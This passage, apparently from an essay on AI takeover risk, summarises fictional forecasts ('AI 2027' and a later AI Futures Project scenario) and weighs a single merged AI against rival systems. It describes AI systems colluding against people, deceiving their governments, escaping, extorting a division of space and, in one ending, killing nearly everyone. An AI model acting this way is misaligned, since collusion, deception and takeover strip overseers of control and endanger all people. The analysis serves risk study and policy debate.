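Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast, imagines what might happen if people let rival AI systems build the joint agent for them. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese systems, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, secretly have goals of their own. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, but doesn't warn anyone. The two agree to support each other against people, and each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons.

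By 2029 the United States and China are heavily armed, and their AI systems propose a way out: a single successor, Consensus-1, that will replace both systems. Its official purpose is the success of both countries and of everyone else. The two systems design it and its hardware together. International monitors watch as each country replaces the old model on all its chips.

The treaty's monitors can verify that the chips are running Consensus-1, but they can't check its goals, which its designers chose as a compromise between their own. Consensus-1 waits until it is sure of winning, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its factories.

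The later AI Futures Project scenario spells out the gradual transfer of power and has a milder ending, because a third system, Elara-3, is loyal to people. Agent-4, an escaped American system, and Deep-2, its Chinese ally, have acquired weapons and threaten to use them. The three systems agree to build a version of Consensus-1 that will enforce both an arms control treaty and a secret division of space. Deep-2 will get half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

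Consensus-1 needs to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making chips that can run nothing else takes nearly a year. Meanwhile, governments shut down about 90% of AI computing power and search for hidden data centres. The treaty could collapse during those months, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 remain ready to attack if it does. Even at the end, the three systems are only fairly sure that Consensus-1 has the goals they intended.

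Before the talks, Agent-4 and Deep-2 had estimated their chance of taking over at only 10%. If people cared about resources alone, giving up three-quarters of the universe to avoid a 10% risk of losing it all would be a very bad deal. It makes sense only if they value a quarter of the universe at least 90% as much as the whole, or care enough about avoiding the deaths a war would cause. Both are quite plausible, and the two hostile systems exploit this by demanding more than their strength would justify, which is the same kind of extortion as the threat to "wreck" in the merge game. A stronger position brings better terms, as in the other ending of *AI 2027*, where the American AI system is loyal and has far more computing power than its Chinese rival. It gives the rival some resources in deep space in exchange for cooperation.

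These stories show how much depends on whether any of the systems that design the joint agent represents people, and which people. In the later story, most of the world, including China's leaders, learns about the division of space only when it is too late. The stories are not evidence about what will happen, and Daniel Kokotajlo himself commented that the later one felt a little too fast and too optimistic.

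### One agent or several rivals

A joint agent that held all power could stop AI systems from fighting each other, and such a fight would probably kill or injure people. But if its goals were wrong, no rival could restrain it and nobody could repair it.

Whether war between AI systems or a flawed joint agent is the greater danger depends partly on time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rival AI systems have a 2% chance each year of starting a war that people don't survive, and that a joint agent built today has a 30% chance of having goals that are fatal to people. The cumulative risk of war passes 30% after about 18 years, so if neither risk could be reduced, people would eventually do better with the joint agent. But if ten more years of research would reduce the joint agent's risk to 10%, people who wait ten years and then hand over power have a 0.98¹⁰ × 0.9 = 74% chance of surviving,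 compared with 70% if they hand it over now. An uneasy peace can therefore be worth prolonging if people are learning how to check a joint agent's goals.

Rivalry between AI systems also gives people someone to bargain with. Redwood describes an early AI system as able to side either with people or with a later AI system. People have an advantage because they can negotiate openly now, while the later system doesn't exist yet. They lose that advantage once two capable systems are running and can talk to each other, as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do. After a merger, people have nobody left to make a better offer to.

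AI systems that don't care about people will merge when it suits their own goals, whatever the risk to everyone else. People can influence the timing only while they still control the systems. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out a scenario that Kokotajlo's team would prefer. In this scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, and spend a decade cautiously working out how to give AI systems the right goals. The two governments would face many of the same problems as two AI systems, including hidden data centres and shifts in power. But the plan keeps the process reversible, so people could change course if they discovered a mistake.
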